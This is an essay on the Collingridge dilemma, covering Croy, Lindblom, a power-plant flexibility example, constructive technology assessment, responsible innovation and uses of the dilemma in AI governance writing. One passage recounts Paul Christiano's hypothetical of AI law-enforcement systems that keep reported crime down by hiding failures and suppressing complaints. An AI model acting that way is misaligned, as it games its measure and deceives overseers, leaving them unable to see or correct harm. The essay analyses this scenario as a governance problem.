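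The same page has led to disagreement about whether the criteria really differ. Collingridge writes there that one may view the art of deciding under ignorance in "three equivalent ways": as making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, or keeping future options open. Croy accepts that these are equivalent and argues that one difficulty, the price, affects all three. Genus and Stirling also report that Collingridge called his strategies equivalent, though their list is longer and includes escape from the hedging circle and less dogmatic experts. But they say he distinguished controllability from corrigibility. On their reading, corrigibility concerns how easily people can correct a particular error, while controllability also concerns how well, cheaply and quickly the wider society can change the direction of a technology's development.

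McEvoy's exhaust filters show why the distinction might matter. They would have corrected much of one error, the lead in the air, without giving more influence to people who wanted fewer cars. The three formulations probably amount to the same thing when one planner has one goal, because a planner who can easily reverse a decision has kept other options open. They differ when some people operate a technology and others want it to develop differently.

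The wording on page 38 supports Croy's reading, but Genus and Stirling's fits better with Collingridge's wish to give more people a say over technology. The items on the longer list are hardly equivalent in any strict sense, though, since a country with open-minded experts can still build an inflexible dam.

### Lindblom and small steps

A society that has to learn from its mistakes should make them small and one at a time. Collingridge found a theory of how governments might do this in the work of Charles Lindblom. Lindblom (1959), *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, which established his reputation, starts with an administrator who has to make a policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, from strict central control to the abolition of all public controls. Or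 the administrator could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and ignore most of the rest for now.

Lindblom called the comprehensive method the root and the limited one the branch. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of the article, compares the two. Someone using the root method calls a policy good if it is the best means to an agreed end. Someone using the branch method usually calls it good if the various analysts agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons. Users of the branch method openly neglect important outcomes, alternatives and values, and depend on later steps to make up for what they missed. The summary therefore recommends enlarging future options and building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start.

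Genus and Stirling identify two parts of incrementalism that mattered to Collingridge: policies change by small steps, which may add up to a large change, and the people affected keep adjusting to one another, which prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge wrote in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires coordination between interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". He also went beyond Lindblom's example of inflation by applying the idea to hardware. A central bank can raise interest rates a little, but a half-built dam is no use for holding back water. Collingridge concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, which turns a theory about how governments should decide into a reason for rejecting certain technologies.

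Small steps don't guarantee that a decision can be reversed. In Arthur's model of lock-in, buyers gradually commit a whole market to one technology through individual purchases. Leaded petrol became entrenched through increases of a few octane numbers at a time. Small steps protect people only if they check the result of each step before taking the next and are willing to stop.

A group with a veto can prevent a government from rushing into a bad commitment, but once the technology is in use, its manufacturers can also veto the remedy. The Ethyl Corporation had no veto over the American rules on lead, so it had to ask a court to set them aside. Genus and Stirling also acknowledge a tension between taking small steps and making urgent, large-scale changes, such as those needed to deal with climate change. They suggest that small steps may sometimes add up to a transformation, but admit that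 the tension remains.

Critics have also accused incrementalism of lacking goals and favouring the status quo. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's attack on comprehensive analysis has held up well but that his positive strategy has done less well, and calls Lindblom's article "a spent intellectual force". Bendor quotes a 1993 essay in which Collingridge and Edward Woodhouse, both sympathetic to incrementalism, had already complained that it had not produced a lively research tradition.

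The philosopher Ibo van de Poel tries to make trial and error more exact by treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, reproduces his sixteen conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several could have come from Collingridge, such as monitoring, avoiding lock-in, and being able and willing to stop. Others cover matters that Lindblom's mutual adjustment leaves to bargaining. For example, democratically legitimate bodies must approve the experiment, and the people subject to it must be able to withdraw. Withdrawal would be hard to arrange for petrol fumes, because people cannot easily avoid breathing them.

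### One large plant or ten small ones

A constructed example shows how the criteria work and what following them costs. A country may need another 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity, or only 400. It can order one 1,000 MW plant for 1,000 in some currency, or ten 100 MW units, one after another, for 120 each. Planners learn the actual demand in time to stop after the fourth unit if 400 MW is enough. The example ignores interest, running costs and any shortage during construction.

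If the country needs the full 1,000 MW, the ten units cost 1,200 and the large plant saves 200. If it needs only 400 MW, four units cost 480 and the small units save 520. Let *p* be the probability of low demand. The expected cost of choosing small units is

1,200(1 − *p*) + 480*p* = 1,200 − 720*p*

and the large plant costs 1,000 either way. The two are equal when 720*p* = 200, which makes *p* equal to 200/720, or about 28 per cent. The large plant is the better bet only if the chance of low demand is below that.

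Whether flexibility is worth the 200 depends on the four quantities in Collingridge's definition. Changing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the example | Large plant saves, if demand is high | Small units save, if demand is low | Chance of low demand above which small units are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 520 | 28% |
| Monitoring demand adds 50 to the cost of the small units | 250 | 470 | 35% |
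| Planners can stop only after the seventh unit | 200 | 160 | 56% |
| Cancelling the last six units costs 100 | 200 | 420 | 32% |
| The owners of an unneeded large plant recover 300 | 200 | 220 | 48% |

The slower response is the most important of these changes. If the planners don't stop until the ninth unit, they will have spent 1,080, and the large plant is cheaper whatever happens to demand. Small units are therefore of little use if the government keeps building them out of habit.

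Some decision rules do not use probabilities. One is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The large plant can cost at most 1,000 and the small units at most 1,200, so this rule favours the large plant. Another is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the difference between what a choice cost and what the better choice would have cost. The greatest possible regret is 520 for the large plant and 200 for the small units, so this rule favours the small units. The two rules give opposite answers, though both seem reasonable. Both also require a complete list of outcomes, which a planner deciding under ignorance does not have.

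### Can anyone judge the price?

Croy's main objection is that people cannot judge whether flexibility is worth its cost without the predictions that Collingridge rules out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate what monitoring air pollution would cost or how much damage the pollution would do. Yet a developer has a limited budget and must decide how much of it to spend on finding and correcting errors. The costs of flexibility are hardest to measure early in a technology's life, which is when Collingridge hoped flexibility would help most.

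Croy's objection applies more to some figures in the power-station example than to others. The calculation needs a probability of low demand and a figure for what flexibility would then save, here 520, and he is right that the planners cannot look these up. But they can get the extra cost of 200 from the manufacturers, because it depends on the price of the equipment and not on what the equipment does to society. They can get construction times and unit sizes the same way. Croy therefore goes too far in suggesting that the whole cost of corrigibility is unknowable at the start.

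He also objects to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite, so he thinks it makes no sense to maximise it. People want *desirable* options, and they need predictions to tell which those are. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but however many options each has left, a country that has spent 1,000 on an unneeded plant is worse off than one that has spent 480, because it has less money for almost anything else. Measuring flexibility by the cost of changing course avoids the problem of counting options.

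Collingridge's best reply is in his 1982 book *Critical Decision Making*. He imagines a controller who steers a system through an environment, receiving signals about how the system is behaving and adjusting it in response. Each adjustment takes time to work. A controller who must choose between two systems without knowing what will happen in the environment can base the choice only on the systems themselves. Collingridge writes that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself" (p. 146).

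Suppose something makes the planners stop building power stations and abandon whatever they have built, such as a design fault, a cheaper source of electricity, or a hazard nobody has yet imagined. They lose 120 if this happens after the first small unit and 960 if it happens after the eighth, which is still less than the 1,000 they would have lost on the large plant. The planners can work this out without estimating demand or knowing what the surprise will be, so the reply holds even for outcomes nobody has listed.

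Planners cannot judge flexibility from the equipment alone. Bergen, who studied nuclear power in India, France and the United States, cites later work by Collingridge and James on social causes of inflexibility. These include centralised decisions, a widely shared technical mission and the concentration of expertise in one organisation. Together, they can create a strong coalition for continuing a project. Ten identical units might therefore be easy to stop in one country and almost impossible to stop in another. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge regarded judgements of flexibility as provisional and wanted people to keep scrutinising them.

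Bergen also distinguishes two parts of reversibility. People must be able to stop developing and deploying a technology, and they must be able to undo its undesirable results. Small units make it easier to stop. But if the ten units were small nuclear reactors, stopping after four would still leave the radioactive waste from those four, some of it hazardous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. A comparison based only on money already spent would leave out this waste.

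Croy replies that people develop technologies to get benefits that exceed the costs, not to have something flexible. Whether flexibility helps with that depends on the environment as well as the system. Some mistakes are inevitable, but if they are rare or trivial, heavy spending on finding and correcting them is wasted. Anyone who wants to justify that spending has to show that the mistakes will probably be serious enough. In the example, the planners cannot decide whether to pay 200 for the small units just from knowing that those units lose less in a surprise. If they are almost certain that demand will be high and nothing will go wrong, they should build the large plant.

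This seems right, and it means that Collingridge still needs some prediction, but a much less demanding kind than the one he rejected. The planners only have to judge whether the chance of low demand is above or below 28 per cent, and they can look at how often similar forecasts have been badly wrong. Genus and Stirling attribute this kind of reasoning to Collingridge, who thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they lacked operational knowledge of the technology they were deciding on. If a third of earlier forecasts had been far too high, that would be a reason to buy the small units, even if nobody could say what would go wrong this time.

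The record is also flawed, because the hedging circle can make an excessive forecast look accurate afterwards. A record of earlier power stations is of little use for a technology unlike any before it, which is the case Collingridge most wanted to cover. In that case, the cost of flexibility remains a matter of judgement. Economists have since developed ways to calculate the value of keeping a choice open, known as option value, but these methods also need some estimate of what may happen in the future.

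### Some corrigible options among several

Croy's own proposal requires less prediction than a rule that every technology should be corrigible. He thinks people in complete ignorance have no reason to prefer one line of development to another, so they might as well choose at random or divide their money equally. This is too strong if they can at least compare the costs of stopping, as the planners in the example can. When people know a little, but not enough to pick a winner, Croy recommends developing a varied set of alternatives that always includes some corrigible ones. As predictions become more reliable, the case for particular alternatives grows stronger and variety matters less.

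He accepts that dangers may justify corrigible designs and slow development once experience has shown what those dangers are. Slow development produces fewer mistakes in a given time and leaves more time to react to them. Collingridge came close to this position in a later chapter in *Accident and design*, a collection on risk management, where he recommended flexible technologies surrounded by a diversity of others.

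Croy applied the proposal to computers in education. In the 1990s, some developers were building expert systems to take over decisions from teachers, and one system had replaced graduate teaching assistants in assessing students' work. Others were building decision support systems, which gave teachers information and analysis but left the decisions to them. Croy judged the support systems more corrigible because teachers adapt to unfamiliar situations and can learn from a single case. He wanted universities to develop support systems as vigorously as expert systems, without abandoning the latter, and to monitor both from early on.

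He limited this conclusion to the case where computers do not come to equal people in judgement and learning. Even if they did, a university that had kept its teaching assistants could change its mind more easily than one that had to hire and train new ones, regardless of whether people or computers marked better.

Spreading the investment works better for a series of large decisions than for a single one. A country that needs one 1,000 MW plant cannot usefully build most of it. A country planning to add 10,000 MW could order eight large plants and two sets of ten small units. If it needs all the electricity, it will pay 10,400, which is 4 per cent more than the 10,000 for ten large plants. Using only small units would have cost 20 per cent more. If it turns out to need only 9,400 MW, it can stop one set after the fourth unit and pay 9,680, whereas ten large plants would still have cost 10,000.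 But the country also has to keep small units available. If large plants get cheaper with every order, as the leading technology improves with every adoption in Arthur's model, two sets of small units may not be enough to keep their makers in business.

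## How the dilemma passed through technology policy and law

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would stay easy to change. Many scholars and officials who faced the same problem, during his career and after, focused on the design stage.

### Constructive technology assessment

In 1984 the Dutch government asked for a new kind of technology assessment that would help people work out what they needed from new technologies while decisions were still open. Two years later the government founded an organisation for this work, now the Rathenau Institute, which helped develop constructive technology assessment. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe this approach as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening the way people design, develop and introduce technologies.

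Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, explains the reasoning behind constructive assessment. Ordinary assessors examine options that engineers have already designed, so they can influence public policy but rarely the technology itself. In constructive assessment, users, citizens and regulators negotiate with the designers from the start and through each redesign. Because technologies develop unpredictably, Schot advises managers to look for social effects throughout a project and arrange the work so that they can postpone or alter choices. The design of one waste site, for example, allowed later changes to reduce risk, which gave engineers and social groups time to negotiate what would count as safe. This advice is close to Collingridge's, though Schot doesn't discuss him.

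The Dutch trials had mixed results. In a sustainable technology programme that began in 1993, managers were under pressure to attract businesses, and most projects left out users and citizens. One project, on protein foods that might replace meat, brought firms and universities together with consumer and environmental groups for three meetings. Developers learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several participants started new research programmes. But nobody discussed whether people's values about food might change, and the wider group had no role in the research that followed.

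In 1996 the government opened its plans for expanding Rotterdam harbour to a year of public debate. Participants' estimates of the new space needed ranged from nothing to 2,000 hectares. The organisers announced general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018, but the non-governmental organisations disagreed, saying that harbour companies were using their land inefficiently because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted ground. The government decided to build. It also agreed to study some of the consequences in more detail, which Schot thinks would not have happened without the debate. Of the participants surveyed, 71 per cent said citizens had little influence on the outcome.

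Schot helped to develop the approach and had no comparison projects, so these cases are weak evidence of how well it works. They do suggest that early participation can more easily improve a design than reopen the question of whether to build at all. Before the new harbour existed, the companies that wanted it already had habits and costs that favoured expansion. A technology that extends an older system can therefore be partly entrenched before anyone builds it.

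### The founding problem of responsible innovation

Responsible innovation developed from similar concerns. It is a policy approach in which researchers and funders are meant to anticipate effects, include the public, reflect on their purposes and respond to what they learn. *Responsible research and innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) lists "continuing angst concerning the dilemma of control" among the reasons for policy-makers' growing interest in it. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme running through Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, and American agencies invoked it in their plans for nanotechnology.

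Genus and Stirling report that some advocates present the approach as a direct answer to Collingridge. These advocates argue that societies can overcome the dilemma if researchers think harder about what they are doing and the public has a say "upstream", before the main commitments are made. Genus and Stirling wrote their review because they thought these advocates had adopted Collingridge's problem without most of his answer to it.

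Genus and Stirling name ten works on responsible innovation that invoke the dilemma. Only the more detailed accounts mention corrigibility, and they usually reduce Collingridge's approach to monitoring for mistakes and choosing paths that people can correct. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge is cited often but engaged with only shallowly. They do not count citations or grade how closely each author read the book, so this is a judgement by two specialists, based mainly on what they found missing.

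Most of what writers on responsible innovation leave out of Collingridge's work concerns the control horn of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. They discuss entrenchment as a cause but tend to ignore competition, large scale and dogmatic experts. Some cite Collingridge without noticing how much he owed to Lindblom's idea of making policy in small steps. Genus and Stirling add that many are unclear about his objection to combining every kind of ignorance into a single probability.

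These omissions could matter in practice. Suppose a research council consults the public about a new reactor, commissions scenarios of possible futures and asks its engineers to reflect on their motives. It has then done much of what responsible innovation requires. But if the reactor takes ten years to build and nearly all the cost is capital, the council will find it no easier to change course than if it had consulted nobody. Advocates do ask for "responsiveness", which Stilgoe and colleagues define as a capacity to change direction as values and circumstances change, and Genus and Stirling see Collingridge's influence in that word. But an institution that is willing to change direction can still own equipment that makes doing so ruinously expensive.

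Genus and Stirling also think the field neglects accountability. They say funders often start with a technology that powerful interests already favour and then look for problems it might solve. Discussion of responsible innovation can then be limited to how to introduce that technology, even though the public might have preferred a different one.

Genus and Stirling propose holding innovators to account for features of their work that people can examine now, since it is hard to hold them to account for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. They call these features "Collingridge qualities": inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. Assessing them does not require predicting a technology's effects on society. For example, a company can say how long its factory will take to build and what closing it would cost, even though it may not know what its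 product will do to society.

This works better for flexibility than for inclusion. Including the people a technology will affect requires knowing who they are, which may not yet be known when the technology is young. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge never explained how to identify these people in advance or how to give them real influence over more powerful groups, and they think later writers still struggle with both problems. They conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is democratically, with open disagreement between experts and between interests.

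### Did Collingridge separate technology from society?

A more basic criticism is that Collingridge described technology as something outside society that affects it. Genus and Stirling trace this criticism to Ron Johnston's 1984 article in *Social Studies of Science* and to Asle Kiran's 2012 study of telecare, the use of technology to care for people at home. Kiran objected to the dilemma's simple choice between designing early and correcting late. He thought that in the middle of a technology's development, people from several disciplines should work out what it is for and what it means to its users.

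Collingridge answered Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive. Still, it describes his theory fairly, since entrenchment is largely about firms and habits, and the hedging circle depends on how planners and consumers behave. Edward Parson, the environmental law professor who wrote *Social Control of Technological Risks*, counts the social embedding of technology among the key points on which the dilemma rests. People cannot know a technology's effects early because those effects depend on how others will use it.

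The criticism is stronger against Collingridge's view of who controls technology. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt compare his standpoint to that of an engineer who observes a machine from outside, predicts what it will do and adjusts it. They also think he assumed that innovation runs in a line from science to the market and is easier to control at the scientific end. They argue that much modern research is "technoscience", which has practical purposes from the beginning, so assessors can debate those purposes before the effects appear.

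Debating the purposes of research would give the public a say in them, but it would not have revealed many of the harms that worried Collingridge. The makers of CFCs wanted a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire. Hardly anyone would have objected to that aim, and discussing it would not have shown that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

### The pacing problem

While science policy scholars asked who should take part in design, lawyers worried that law changes more slowly than technology, which they call the pacing problem. In a 2009 book on the digital economy, Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, co-edited a book on the problem in 2011.

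Old laws may not fit new machines. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many countries make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Legislators have to amend such rules before autonomous ships and cars can operate, which takes time but doesn't require them to predict anything difficult.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are different, though legal writers often mention them together and Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, treats them as nearly the same. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know what to prohibit while a technology was young, and it would still struggle to change the technology later. It could have banned leaded petrol overnight, for example, but changing the cars would still have taken McEvoy's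 thirteen years. Conversely, a slow legislature could act too late even if everyone had known a technology's effects from the start.

The distinction between the pacing problem and the dilemma affects what counts as a remedy. Thierer and his co-authors favour "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary standards, partly because officials can revise it faster than statutes. Faster revision helps with the pacing problem, but it helps with the dilemma only if it also brings earlier knowledge of the technology's effects or makes the technology easier to change.

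### One dilemma, opposite policies

Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", letting people try new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they arise. He regards the dilemma mainly as an argument used by his opponents. He thinks scholars who invoke it usually want some version of the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that an innovation is safe before introducing it. But the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on can support his position just as well, since rules written without that knowledge will miss some harms and prevent some benefits.

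Like any argument for waiting, Thierer's depends on late control being good enough. He defends that premise by saying that societies have repeatedly adapted to new technologies and "muddled through", and that neither technology nor government fully determines the other. Lindblom also used the phrase "muddling through", but Collingridge wanted to reserve the method for technologies that people could adopt in small steps. Thierer's argument is therefore much stronger for a phone app than for a network of power stations.

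Thierer also argues that technology now moves too fast for traditional regulation. This does not obviously favour waiting, because a slow government that wants to act in time has to start earlier, and with less knowledge, than a fast one. If a law takes five years to pass and a technology becomes entrenched in eight, legislators have three years to learn about it before they must start. If entrenchment takes only six years, they have one year.

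The case for early restriction depends on the premise that mistaken early rules do less harm than late ones, which is more likely if officials can easily lift the early rules. Chesterman's example of acting too soon is stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. Early laws can also outlive the circumstances they were written for. Under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. Chesterman's example of acting too late is social media, where governments are struggling with harms after two decades of inaction.

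Supporters of early public involvement seem at first to need neither premise, because they ask people what they want from a technology without claiming to know what it will do. Thierer includes "upstream governance" among the disguised forms of the precautionary principle. This is unfair to constructive assessment, because Schot treats public resistance as a sign that a design needs more work and lets participants decide which outcomes are desirable.

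But involving the public early works only if participants have the power to alter the design, which most of those surveyed in Rotterdam thought they lacked. Their views must also remain a good guide once they have lived with the technology. They might not, so it must still be possible to change course later. In Schot's own example, companies sold the telephone as a practical tool for business and the household and tried to discourage idle chat, until customers showed them how much they valued chatting.

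### Parson's ways round the dilemma

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats knowledge and control as varying separately, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. His most extreme cases are risks from scientific research. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. Similar fears later arose about making lethal influenza viruses more transmissible, and about collisions in new particle accelerators. Experts could not agree on whether the risks were real, so knowledge was about as poor as it could be.

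Control was unusually strong, however. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions, and the scientists belonged to small networks whose members knew one another. The biologists paused the DNA experiments, assessed the risks and resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Parson admits that this may have been luck. If nobody could really estimate the danger, the assessments may have been little more than a formality before the scientists took an unknown risk.

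He expects future risks to be harder to manage because more of them will depend on what people choose to do with versatile tools. Gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists can make new microbes at home, he thinks the only options are to intervene earlier, in research and development, or to hope for the best.

To intervene earlier, governments would have to take more speculative evidence seriously. Parson wants assessors to ask how people might want to use a new capability, and to state their uncertainty instead of waiting for standard scientific proof. Governments would also have to accept some excessive control as a precaution, including restrictions on research that seems likely to produce dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities. Because many of these rules would be wrong in some way, officials would need the power to tighten, loosen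 or redirect them as they learned more.

Parson wants rules that are easy to correct, whereas Collingridge wanted technologies that are. A government can have easily corrected rules without easily corrected technologies. If an agency permits a technology under light rules and later decides to tighten them, firms and customers will have come to depend on what it now wants to forbid. Loosening a strict rule will usually be easier, because the firms it restrains will be asking for the change. This supports Parson's willingness to start strict, unless the strict rule also benefits some firms, such as established ones that it protects from new competitors.

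Parson's proposal would also give technically expert bodies more authority, including some say over which technologies and uses the rules cover. He concedes that this raises questions of accountability and democratic legitimacy. Genus and Stirling's proposal would shift power the other way, as they worry that experts already have too much influence and the public too little. Both positions have some basis in Collingridge, who wanted rapid correction and a say for excluded people. These aims can conflict, because decisions take longer when more people can contest them.

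### The writers who carried it into AI

Croy had already connected the dilemma with AI in 1996, when he compared expert systems in teaching with systems that left decisions to teachers. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes had predicted that by 2020 or soon afterwards, students would hold Socratic dialogues with a computer tutor. Bloom then found that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes of thirty, which gave developers a strong reason to try to automate tutoring. Croy observed that developers had not made the effects on students and teachers a primary concern.

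Croy could not predict those effects either, but he thought that decades of experience with educational television, radio and programmed textbooks had shown where to look for them. These innovations had often disappointed, and had threatened values that teachers cared about. His article seems to have had little influence on the later debate, and neither Genus and Stirling nor Liebert and Schmidt cite it.

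The people who later brought this way of thinking to AI came mostly from ethics and law. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who had co-written a book on machine morality, argued in *A Dangerous Master* (2015) that it is better to govern technologies early in their development than to regulate them once they are deeply entrenched. Wallach and Marchant proposed committees to coordinate the governance of emerging technologies, and later applied the idea to AI and robotics. Marchant also co-wrote "The Problems With Forbidding Science", which Parson cites among the measured objections to early bans.

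Parson included AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many activities with different risks. A rule based on the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and developers may be able to avoid it by slightly changing their methods.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, deals with a similar difficulty in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which grew out of his 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen. According to Chesterman, who reviewed the book, Maas uses Collingridge to help decide when to act on AI. Maas doubts that governments should ban AI techniques, since most have both good and bad uses, and proposes focusing on capabilities instead. He also rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is too speculative, or too inevitable, for anyone to make meaningful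 choices about it now.

Chesterman's main complaint is that Maas writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times, even though states and AI companies have different powers and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. Chesterman also argues that major changes in global institutions have usually required a crisis, as when the United Nations followed the Second World War. If he is right, governments may know in time that AI needs new institutions and still not build them until after a crisis.

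## How AI safety and governance texts cite the dilemma

Writers on AI often cite the dilemma only to name the problem of when to act. Some base an argument on it, usually for acting early, making rules that can adapt, or improving forecasts.

### A name for the timing problem

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviews how AI could affect science, cooperation, power, knowledge and values for generations to come. Its discussion of science cites the Collingridge dilemma as one of four reasons why governments already lag behind technology. To keep pace, governments have to anticipate a technology's effects before changing it becomes "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (a phrase from Collingridge's book), and anticipating them is hard. The other reasons are that developers know more about their products than regulators do, companies can pay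 higher salaries than governments, and interest groups lobby to keep policies that benefit them. If AI speeds up biotechnology, for example, governments could fall even further behind, and dangerous pathogens could become easier to engineer.

The survey therefore applies the dilemma to technologies that AI might help create, and only to help explain the pacing problem. Hiring more experts and paying them better would help with the first two reasons for delay but would do little about the dilemma.

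Clarke and Whittlestone later come much closer to Collingridge's theory, though they don't mention him, when they describe a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A government hands law enforcement to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls, so the government trains fewer people to do the work. When someone proposes giving the work back to people, others reasonably object that the country can't manage without the AI systems. The systems have become entrenched, much as leaded petrol did.

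The scenario is also worse than the cases Collingridge wrote about. The AI systems keep reported crime down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, so the harm becomes harder to see as the technology matures. Collingridge assumed that time would bring knowledge. If it doesn't, waiting makes change harder without revealing more about the harm. Monitoring would then have to rely on information that the systems cannot influence, such as interviews with victims of crime.

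*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes the dilemma in a boxed optional note. The note gives both horns but cites no source and doesn't indicate that Collingridge offered an answer. It comes at the end of a discussion of accidents, before one about companies that knowingly accept risks.

Two of the chapter's examples of accidents could have illustrated Collingridge's answer, which was to consider how easily mistakes could be corrected when choosing a technology. One is the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. The other happened at OpenAI, where someone accidentally reversed a sign while the company was training a version of its GPT-2 language model, so the training rewarded the most offensive text the model could produce. The staff were asleep and found the problem when the run had finished. Neither group foresaw its mistake, but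 OpenAI's was far easier to correct because it had lost only one training run, whereas industry had spent decades putting CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans.

Grey and Segerie also describe something like the control horn under the name "enfeeblement", the gradual loss of human skills as people delegate more tasks to AI. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but together these decisions could make it practically impossible to go back, "even if the risks become apparent". A reader who skipped the optional note would still learn about entrenchment from this passage, but not what to do about it.

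Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, present the dilemma and the pacing problem as challenges in regulating any new technology. Their tool scores AI policies on how much they emphasise safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. None of these categories covers how easily legislators could change a policy, or whether the policy would help keep AI itself easy to change. Since they warn that detailed rules can fix early assumptions in law, a score for ease of amendment would have been a natural addition.

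Chesterman likewise uses the dilemma as a label, in a single sentence that explains how Maas approaches the question of when to act.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021), which proposes a way to develop data-driven technologies responsibly, applies the name Collingridge dilemma to a somewhat different problem. It quotes Raji and colleagues, who observe that developers struggle to identify the harm their systems may do before release and may be unable to trace a problem to its source afterwards. In this version, the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than entrenchment, because people may never find out what caused the harm. Better records would help trace a fault, but they would not have helped Britain replace its refineries. *Ethical Assurance* does recommend leaving time in a project to return to earlier steps when a problem appears late, a modest form of Collingridge's remedy.

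### Arguments for acting early

Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, uses the dilemma to argue that quantum computing deserves attention while the technology barely exists. A large quantum computer could simulate molecules well enough to speed up research on drugs and materials. It might also help people make a virus more dangerous, or let a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its designers did not intend) do its own scientific research. Schiffer cites a forecast of a 50% chance that a machine with 1,000 error-corrected quantum bits will exist by the 2040s.

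Schiffer, who dates Collingridge's book to 1982, concludes that people should be alert early, while they can still control the technology, and calls for research on reducing the risks. Collingridge could have accepted this, since such research costs little and commits nobody to a particular kind of computer. He would probably have added that designers should think about how to withdraw access to such machines, in case the research misses the main danger.

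*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) takes its definition of the dilemma from the ethicist Bernd Stahl, under which people can change a technology fairly easily at first but find it harder later "when the consequences become more visible". The definition only implies that people know little about the consequences early on, which makes the dilemma sound like simple advice to deal with ethical problems early. Developers can follow that advice for problems they know how to look for, such as biased training data, but not for the unforeseen problems that concerned Collingridge. The paper also recommends that developers be able to raise ethical issues without fear of repercussions. This would help even with unforeseen problems, because a company is likely to correct a mistake sooner if its staff feel free to report it.

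Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, relies on the dilemma more heavily. The index scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems are sentient (able to feel pleasure or suffering). It covers policy, institutions, research, professional training, public debate and the capacity to adapt. The United Kingdom scores highest, at 49 out of 100. Rost thinks the dilemma gives the philosophical case for precaution "empirical teeth", and uses both horns to argue that countries should prepare now, while AI designs and institutions are still flexible.

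That overstates what the dilemma can show. Collingridge supported it with historical cases, none of which is evidence about sentience or about how hard it would be to change how sentient machines are treated. Rost also reads it as a warning that "delayed governance is ineffective governance", which is stronger than Collingridge's claim that late control is costly and slow. The missing knowledge may also not come with time. Rost cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who expects rival theories of consciousness to give contradictory verdicts about the same AI systems.

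Rost's recommendation is better than this argument for it. Countries would set up expert committees and train doctors, lawyers and other professionals to deal with claims about sentient AI. They could keep developing AI, which they might have to stop under the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a moratorium until 2050 on work that could create artificial consciousness. A country that prepares will have wasted some salaries and training if AI never becomes sentient, but can respond sooner if it does. Rost makes much the same comparison, and it supports preparation without relying on the Collingridge dilemma.

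*Radical Optionality* makes a similar argument about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It describes the dangers of acting too early and too late, and recommends that governments start now to build their capacity to respond, because this takes a long time. Collingridge counted long lead times among the features that make a technology inflexible, but the lead time here is the time governments need to build that capacity.

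*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that late action may fail because harm can spread too fast. For example, a flaw in a widely used automated share-trading tool could cause failures to cascade through the market before regulators had enough information to justify stepping in. This could happen even if nobody had built habits or equipment around the tool. The paper therefore stresses responding quickly and on a large scale, and suggests that automated oversight may be necessary despite its shortcomings. Entrenchment calls for other measures, such as keeping alternatives available, because people may be unable to do without a technology even if a regulator spots the problem instantly.

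Ignorance can also be a reason to hold back from regulating a technology. Robert Wiblin posted an interview with the policy analyst Dean Ball on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. Ball says, "We just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology", and worries that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. For example, legislators might regulate models by the computing power used to train them when it would have been better to regulate companies.

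Ball in effect applies the control horn of the dilemma to regulation, since rules, like machines, become hard to change once firms and officials have adjusted to them. Collingridge would have recognised this danger, because passing a law is also a decision that may turn out to be mistaken. But the same worry could lead legislators to pass laws that expire after a few years unless renewed.

### Arguments for rules that adapt

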